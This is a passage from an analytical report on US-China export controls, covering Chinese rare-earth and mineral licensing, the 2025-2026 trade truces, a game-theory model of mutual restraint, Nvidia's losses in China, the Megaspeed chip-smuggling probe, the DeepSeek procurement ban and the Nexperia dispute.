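Replacing Chinese rare earths takes years. The Australian company Lynas began building a refinery in Malaysia in 2008 and started production in 2013, but it did not produce separated dysprosium until May 2025. Investors also worry that Beijing will lift its controls once a rival plant opens, and that cheap Chinese material will then bankrupt the plant. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to remove that risk for MP Materials, which owns the American rare earth mine, by guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years. After China held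 back rare earths during a 2010 dispute over islands, Japan took more than a decade to cut its dependence on Chinese supply from about 90% to about 60%.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, germanium in optical fibre and night-vision lenses, and antimony in flame retardants and ammunition. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

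In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. The requirement began on 1 August, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month. China extended the controls to antimony in September 2024, and exports of antimony products fell by 97% in October. The price of antimony more than tripled during 2024, to nearly $40,000 a tonne. Germanium cost just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and almost $5,000 by September 2025.

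These licences applied to buyers everywhere. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing issued Announcement 46, which targeted only the United States. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The second, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), rules out sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and requires stricter checks on graphite.

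The ban leaked much as the American chip controls did. From December 2024 to April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country refines much antimony, so much of it was probably Chinese. Announcement 46 forbids people in any country to pass Chinese material on to American buyers, but Chinese officials can't inspect warehouses in Mexico. For antimony, the ban seems to have raised costs and lengthened routes more than it cut off supply.

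### The shortages of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets containing some of them. It applied to exports to all countries, so the dispute between Washington and Beijing also hurt European and Japanese factories.

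China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier, and only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. By early June European car-part makers had filed hundreds of licence applications and received approval for about a quarter, and several production lines had shut down, according to their trade association. The price of terbium in Europe rose from $965 to $3,000 a kilogram within about a month.

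Magnet exports recovered after American and Chinese negotiators reached an agreement in London in June, climbing to 6,146 tonnes in August, about five times the May figure. No refinery had opened or closed in the meantime, so most of the shortage must have come from how slowly officials issued licences. This makes the control unusually flexible, because Beijing can tighten or loosen it within weeks without changing the rule.

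Some shortages lasted much longer. Yttrium, used in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and protective coatings for chipmaking equipment, became more than forty times as expensive in Europe during 2025. It was still scarce in May 2026, when the White House announced a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths "including yttrium", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit*.

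### The rule on goods made abroad

In October 2025 Beijing greatly expanded its export controls. It added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), refining technology and equipment, some lithium-battery and graphite materials, and certain industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make outside China.

China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) sets out that claim. A foreign company needs a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts containing them, or sputtering targets if Chinese rare earths from the list make up at least 0.1% of the product's value. (A sputtering target is a block of material that a chip factory knocks atoms off to coat a silicon disc with a thin film.) For a motor worth $2,000, the threshold is:

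2,000 × 0.001 = $2

If a Japanese company put $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium into that motor's magnets, it would need Beijing's permission to sell the motor to a customer in the Netherlands. The notice also covers listed goods that foreign companies make from Chinese rare earths with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology.

*China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, compares these provisions to American ones. The 0.1% test resembles the American *de minimis* rule, which covers foreign products with more than a set share of American content, usually 25%. The technology test resembles the foreign direct product rule behind the chip controls. Beijing also extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, ten days after Washington did the same.

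Under the notice, Chinese officials would in principle refuse permits for military users. They would judge other applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or AI with possible military uses. Almost every AI chip falls in the logic chip category. The Chinese word for "foreign" in the notice includes Taiwan, so the rule would also have applied to TSMC's suppliers there.

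Each seller would have to give the next buyer a declaration stating what share of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. The declaration's wording extends the permit requirement beyond the list of controlled goods to any independently usable product that contains a listed part, if that share exceeds 0.1%. Read literally, this could cover an entire lithography machine. China would find this very hard to enforce because it has no customs officers in foreign ports, but it could stop supplying a company it caught violating the rule.

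The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them on 7 November. They have therefore never caused a shortage, and any influence they had on Washington came from the threat of using them.

### What Beijing has paused

China's pauses cover only some of its controls, and none of them repeals anything.

| Chinese control | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
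|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony (2023–24) | Sales to all countries | In force |
| Announcement 46, first clause (December 2024) | Dual-use goods for American military users or purposes | In force |
| Announcement 46, second clause (December 2024) | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Paused to 27 January 2027 |
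| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Sales to all countries | In force |
| Additions to the controlled list (October 2025) | Five more rare earths, refining technology and equipment, some battery, graphite and diamond products | Paused to 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 61 (October 2025) | Foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese technology | Paused to 10 January 2027 |

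An American company can therefore buy Chinese gallium again, but its supplier still needs a licence. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, confirms that the military ban remains in place. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists 11 January 2027 as the date Notice 61 takes effect. Unless Beijing acts before then, the rule on foreign-made goods will begin automatically.

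The White House described the arrangement more generously in 2025, saying that American users and their suppliers would benefit from general licences for rare earths and for the minerals that Announcement 46 restricts, according to Sea and Job, a shipping-industry website. A general licence lets an exporter make repeated shipments without a new application for each, which would remove most of the delay. But *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025. General licences may help some large customers, but they remain at the same ministry's discretion.

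### From the tariff war to the December pause

The current exchange began with tariffs, which by mid-April 2025 had reached 145% on most Chinese goods entering the United States and 125% on American goods entering China. On 12 May negotiators in Geneva cut these rates for 90 days. Washington then accused Beijing of holding up rare-earth licences and, in late May, restricted sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. In London in June, China agreed to ease its rare-earth restrictions in return for the United States easing its new export restrictions. In August both governments extended the tariff truce to 10 November.

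It nearly collapsed before that date. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Beijing announced its October controls on the 9th, and the next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), China agreed to pause the new rare-earth controls and said the United States had agreed to withdraw the extension of its blacklist. Washington also halved the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, and Beijing resumed buying American soybeans. Most of these terms were to last a year.

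The leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026. By then the US Supreme Court had struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, which weakened Washington's position. China agreed to buy Boeing jets and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), American farm goods at a rate of $17 billion a year until 2028. The two governments also planned a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade for goods that raise no security concerns. But NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared their statements and found that neither side would confirm that the truce would continue after November.

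On 22 June, five weeks after that summit, China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. The Pentagon had just labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, called China's response one of the most significant escalations since Busan. Two of the ten companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are the most likely to weaken China's hold on rare earth supply, because they are trying to build an American alternative. No one in any country may now supply them with Chinese dual-use goods, including any refining equipment or materials they still need from China.

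The next round had little to do with AI chips. The US Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese testing laboratories and products including drones, routers and robotics equipment. On 31 July, a day after the two countries' chief trade negotiators spoke by video, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour blacklist. On 5 August, China tightened controls on drone parts for the United States, penalised American testing companies and six other entities, and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. The Commerce Ministry promised further measures if Washington introduced new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

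Talks continued anyway, and in September, around Xi's visit to Washington, negotiators agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods and extend the truce to 10 January 2027. Li (2026) reports in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* that about 90% of the products on each country's list would drop to the ordinary rates that most trading partners pay. The American list includes toys, home appliances and baby products, and the Chinese list includes farm goods, medical devices and coal. The $30 billion is about 7% of what the United States bought from China in 2024 and about a fifth of what it sold there. The negotiators left chips and rare earths out of the deal.

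On 9 November Beijing formally extended its pause on the October 2025 controls. A week later the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the ministry would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", though Beijing's own Notice 61 would have applied the same kind of jurisdiction to foreign magnets.

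Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies, but made little progress on trade. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, alongside talk of AI risks. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its farm group met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th. But China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found that the summit changed no tariffs, and the $30 billion deal was still unfinished afterwards, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

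Beijing then passed up an easy opportunity to retaliate. Its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November, and the ban could have returned without a new announcement. On 24 November, Beijing extended the pause by two months. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, the largest from a Chinese airline since 2017.

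The Straits Times reports several possible reasons for Beijing's restraint. Xi faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and would benefit from calm abroad. Nvidia had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, after Trump lobbied for him, though there is no evidence this influenced the decision. The most convincing explanation is that Beijing doesn't yet know how much the chip rule will hurt. In one forecast, nearly a third of China's advanced compute would have come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, but the loss depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that "we do have many options".

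Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. An American investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity, due to finish around the end of the year, could bring new tariffs. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said negotiators might bargain up to the January deadline (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

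American chip controls explain only some of China's mineral controls. The ban of December 2024 appears to be a response to them, because it came a day after a package of chip restrictions. But tariffs triggered the controls of April 2025, and those of October 2025 followed a blacklist covering many industries. China imposed the measures of June and August 2026 in response to actions by the Pentagon and two civilian agencies, and it has so far taken no countermeasure against the chip rule of November 2026. The AI rivalry is one cause among several, and it probably matters most because it leads each government to treat ordinary trade as a security question.

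### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state with legal power over a hub in a global network can use it against others. In most global networks, they say, a few hubs attract most of the traffic because each new user makes a hub more useful to the next. Their argument challenges economists' long-held expectation that trade makes governments more cautious because both sides lose if it stops.

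Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit its control over a network hub. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to gather information from everything that passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to shut others out. Their main example of both is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

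To use a hub as leverage, a state also needs laws and officials that can control what the companies there do. The United States has had these for decades, while China built them recently, with an export control law in 2020 and detailed regulations on dual-use goods in 2024. This helps explain why Beijing made little use of its dominance in minerals during the first Trump administration's trade war, even though China already refined most of the world's rare earths.

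China's mineral licences create a chokepoint because officials can refuse a shipment. Officials also learn from the applications which foreign factories use which materials, in what quantities and for which customers. The declarations under Notice 61 would have spread such information along the supply chain, and any permit application would have brought it to the ministry.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits minerals less well than payments. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a magnet maker doesn't care how many competitors buy from the same refinery. China's position depends on low costs, experience and years of state support, so high prices and foreign subsidies can weaken it. Each use of the chokepoint gives customers another reason to pay for an alternative. Farrell and Newman expected this response, but developing another source of refined metals is much easier than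 building a second global payments network.

Their theory is also mainly about a strong state that uses a hub against a weaker one. It explains less about two powers that can each cut off something the other needs. Each government then has to consider what the other will do next.

### When mutual restraint holds

In a simple game that models the problem, the United States and China each choose restraint or restriction every year. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points. If only one restricts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both restrict, each gets 1. The numbers are invented to illustrate the idea that each side would like to restrict without suffering retaliation.

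| | China shows restraint | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | 3 each | United States 0, China 5 |
| United States restricts | United States 5, China 0 | 1 each |

If the two governments play only once, both will restrict. A government that restricts scores 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both therefore end up with 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had shown restraint.

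Repetition can change this. Suppose each government threatens to restrict forever if the other does so even once. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to next year compared with this year, so that a payoff of 3 next year is worth 3*w* today. Permanent restraint is then worth:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

A government that breaks the truce gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year:

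5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Restraint is at least as good as breaking the truce when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and breaking the truce 9. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and breaking the truce about 5.4, so the threat does not deter a breach.

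Patience is only part of *w*. A government also has to consider whether the truce will survive long enough to reward good behaviour. If it values next year at 0.9 of this year and thinks a one-year truce has an 80% chance of renewal, its weight on future cooperation is:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This is comfortably above 0.5. (The threshold stays the same if a failed renewal leaves both sides restricting each other.) Now replace the one-year truce with two-month truces, each with the same 80% chance of renewal. The truce must survive six renewals to last a year:

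0.9 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.24

Restraint is no longer worthwhile. The truce would need about a 91% chance of being renewed each time to bring the weight back to 0.5. Announcing a final end to the truce would be even worse, because neither side would have a reason to hold back in the last round. Since each would expect the other to restrict then, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the present.

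This calculation assumes that whoever restricts first benefits for a whole year before the other side's retaliation takes effect. If retaliation starts to hurt after two months, the gain lasts only two months, and so does each round of the game. The weight from one round to the next is then about 0.98 × 0.8, or 0.79, which is again enough to sustain restraint. Short suspensions can help by speeding up retaliation, because Beijing needs only to let one expire. Whether they strengthen or weaken the truce overall depends on how soon retaliation starts to hurt, and foreign companies delay that when they stockpile minerals.

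The two governments have extended the tariff truce each time it was about to expire, in August and November 2025 and again in 2026. This suggests the chance of another renewal is well above 80%, though three extensions are little evidence. The October 2025 crisis happened while a truce was formally in force, so renewal doesn't guarantee restraint.

The game assumes that both sides agree on what counts as a restriction. They disagree about the November chip rule, which Washington presents as closing a loophole in old controls and Beijing says breaks the leaders' understanding. The game also treats each government as one player, but the Pentagon, the communications regulator and Homeland Security all provoked Chinese countermeasures while the White House was trying to preserve the truce. Zhou Mi acknowledged this when he spoke of the "different practices" of American agencies.

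Neither side can credibly threaten to punish the other forever, because both would gain by returning to restraint after a breakdown. They have instead retaliated in limited ways and then negotiated. This keeps one violation from ending all cooperation, but it also reduces the penalty for a violation.

Finally, the payoffs may be wrong or may change. If a government believes that a temporary lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage, restricting alone is worth more to it than 5. If restricting alone is worth *T*, restraint requires a weight of at least (*T* − 3) ÷ (*T* − 1), so raising *T* from 5 to 11 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Refineries outside China and better Chinese chips would have the opposite effect by making each side's restrictions less effective, but a government that expects its chokepoint to weaken may prefer to use it while it still can.

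## Effects on companies and on countries between the two powers

Companies bear most of the immediate burden of export controls. A chipmaker loses a sale, a carmaker stops a production line, and the owner of a data centre in Malaysia has to find out who ultimately owns its tenant. Washington, Beijing or both then put pressure on the countries where these firms operate.

### How the rivalry reaches a company

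A company that loses a market can lose more than that year's sales. Chinese developers wrote much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting that software. For years this work discouraged them from leaving Nvidia. Once a ban forces them to switch, the work of switching back discourages them from leaving Huawei.

Compliance costs money even when every sale is legal. Clifford (2026) reported in *SMIC, ChangXin Memory Chips Face Ban in Proposed US Agency Rule* that Washington proposes to stop federal agencies from buying products that use chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, ChangXin and Yangtze Memory. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the ban would start on 23 December 2027 and carry out part of a defence law for the 2023 budget year. A company that sells printers to a federal agency would need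 to know who made each chip on the circuit boards it buys from suppliers. It might find it cheaper to drop Chinese chips from all its printers than to make two versions, so a procurement ban can also affect sales to other customers.

Sudden rule changes are especially damaging in the chip industry because production takes months. A company commits to factory capacity and memory long before it delivers a processor. If the rules change in between, it has to pay for goods it can't sell.

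Both governments also screen investment. Since January 2025, U.S. rules have required American investors to report some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and have banned others. The rules bar them from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore.

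Companies face pressure to choose one country's technology. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Brazilian or Indonesian firm that bought the chips could therefore get into legal trouble with the United States, even though the United States had no part in the sale.

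### Nvidia's China business

Nvidia earned $17.1 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from customers in China and Hong Kong in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Its main product there was the H20 chip.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter:

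2.5 + 8 = $10.5 billion

Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. This charge is separate from the lost revenue. It covers money Nvidia had spent or committed to spend on goods with no buyer. Few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip, though one later bought about $650 million worth.

Washington promised in July to allow the sales again, but Beijing began to discourage them. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" through which outsiders could track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. Officials then advised Chinese companies against buying the chip, and in September, according to the Financial Times, they told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia product made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.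 Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million. In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

Beijing's security concern had some basis, since members of Congress were proposing to make chip tracking compulsory, but protecting Huawei probably mattered more. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a good reason to keep them from using it.

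The same thing happened with the much more powerful H200. Washington opened the way for sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chip, and Beijing later approved some purchases. In late February Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from them. A company in its position needs approval from two governments, and each can use its approval to bargain with the other.

Nvidia could afford to lose the $10.5 billion in blocked sales, which equalled about 5% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. That revenue rose by 65% to about $216 billion, and buyers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could supply. A firm with weaker demand at home, or one that made a single product for China, would have had much more trouble surviving the same three months.

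### The Megaspeed investigation

Nvidia's larger problem in late 2026 is the chips that may have reached China without permission. The investigation centres on Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, is a Chinese businesswoman with whom Jensen Huang has admitted an affair. (They share a surname but nobody has reported that they are related.)

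In an unusual step, the US Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the case, which appears in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that same month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

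Megaspeed's business was very large. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the results. The contracts cover $13.3 billion worth of Nvidia hardware that the United States would not allow into China. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) One entry records an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, under an agreement with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. That works out at:

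1,520 ÷ 440 ≈ $3.5 million per system

This is roughly the price of a rack with 72 chips. If the systems were such racks, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips, with about 95 times the computing power that now requires a licence when a data centre rents it to a Chinese company.

Renting that computing power to Alibaba was not necessarily illegal at the time. The records concern chips in overseas data centres, and AsiaOne notes that they do not identify the end users or document any hardware reaching China. Although they are weak evidence of smuggling, they strongly indicate how much Chinese demand had moved abroad.

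Other reporting places restricted chips inside China. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026), a New York Times investigation, located nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, from a Chinese data centre back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. But a connection to Alice Huang does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the machines.

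The effect of Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed is also in doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Megaspeed could have done this without buying directly from Nvidia, which supplies chips to computer makers that build servers and sell them on.

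The spying allegation is the least certain part of the case. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset, someone who passed on information, and not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Singapore's police found too little evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that she left in August 2025.

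Jensen Huang lost his job over the scandal on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after AI shares had fallen and President Trump had pressed for his return. The same day, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling occurred further down the supply chain and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he said suspicion of Megaspeed began when the company would not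 let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes during a site visit.

Under the knowledge test in American export law, Huang's defence depends on what Nvidia knew and when. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but this does not clear them because the Megaspeed investigation is still open. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

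Nvidia has created new compliance posts and introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to verify the identity and location of its chips. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries may refuse it. Senators also asked him about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom project, made a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The timing does not prove that the donation influenced the decision, but Nvidia has an obvious reason to seek the administration's favour because its market depends on the administration's licences.

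### Bans on each other's AI

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying and using products from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, but private firms and individuals may still use all of them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry protested against what it described as a ban on Chinese AI in general (廖, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026), but the order targets only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

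Homeland Security had issued the order on 24 July (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. Counted from that date, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. A software supplier that learned of the order in October could have been too late to ask its government customer to request an exception.

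The security case for the ban is strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to servers in China, where the state can demand access. But DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, and an American company can run them on its own machines without sending anything to China. Homeland Security's concern about that use is that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses. The ban on products built with DeepSeek's models is also hard to apply, because a supplier may not know which model is behind a feature it bought from someone else.

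China restricts American AI mainly through limits on hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. By Reuters' count, China's AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, so the guidance closed a large part of the market to Nvidia and its American competitors. The Financial Times reported that some provinces also offered cheaper electricity to data centres with Chinese chips, which helps offset the cost of the extra power those chips use.

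American models were already largely absent from China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, and Beijing requires developers to register AI models before offering them to the public. The two sets of bans have very different commercial effects because DeepSeek gives its models away and probably earned little from American agencies, while Nvidia loses customers who would have paid billions.

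### Nexperia

In autumn 2025 a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, stopped car production on another continent. Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which control the current in lights, airbags and window motors. Many cost a few cents. The company is based in Nijmegen and makes silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but it sent about 70% of its chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, has owned Nexperia since 2019.

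The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid similar restrictions. On 29 September a US ownership rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to their subsidiaries, including Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to gain the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. He feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. On 1 October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of Nexperia's European managers. The Dutch government denied that Washington had influenced its decision. The managers' complaints gave it separate reasons to act, but the timing makes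 it hard to believe that the American rule played no part.

Beijing responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished chips, though European wafers could still enter Dongguan. Late in the month, the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The company had split into two halves, and neither could make a complete product alone.

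Other manufacturers sell similar chips, but a carmaker must test a replacement before using it in a safety system, and testing can take months. Honda halted its factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost at about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. Bosch, the German car-parts maker, cut some workers' hours.

After the Busan truce, China began granting exemptions for civilian chips, the United States suspended the ownership rule, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. These steps did not reunite the company. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of its management and kept Zhang out of his post.

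Nexperia does not make AI chips. The Dutch, US and Chinese governments each acted against a company they distrusted or to protect one they considered their own, and none intended to close a Honda factory. The damage spread because car factories keep few parts in stock and because cheap chips were put into plastic cases mostly in one city, a step nobody had considered strategic.

### Malaysia and Singapore

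Malaysia wants data centres because they bring investment and construction work. Johor, the state next to Singapore, has land and power for them. Chinese companies are important customers. Apex alone paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other firms for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner. But American companies design nearly all the chips that make the data centres valuable.

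Malaysia has made concessions to Washington while trying to keep its Chinese customers. Since July 2025, companies have had to give the Malaysian government at least 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips or shipping them through the country. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia promised to cooperate with American export controls. The US Supreme Court's later ruling against Trump's tariffs removed much of the threat behind that agreement, but Washington can still withhold chips.

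The option of buying Huawei's chips gives Malaysia little leverage. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips in a national project. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after an American official drew attention to it. Even without pressure from Washington, Huawei could not supply a large export market because it makes too few chips.

Singapore's main interest is in protecting its reputation as a place where companies can trade safely with everyone. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers there but shipped less than 2% of its goods there, because many companies use Singapore as an invoicing centre. This is ordinary business, but it also makes Singapore a convenient place to hide where goods are going.

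Singapore prosecutes deception under its own laws but has not promised to enforce America's. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where the machines would go. Its Megaspeed inquiry concerns possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reported. Both countries are stepping up their investigations, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The new American licence rules apply to both countries despite their enforcement efforts, which weakens their incentive to cooperate. But a visible failure to enforce could lead to tighter restrictions, because the commerce secretary can restrict a country further.

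### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has more influence than most countries of its size because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML has never sold one to China. Its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer several times. China bought many of these older machines before tighter Dutch controls took effect. It accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024.

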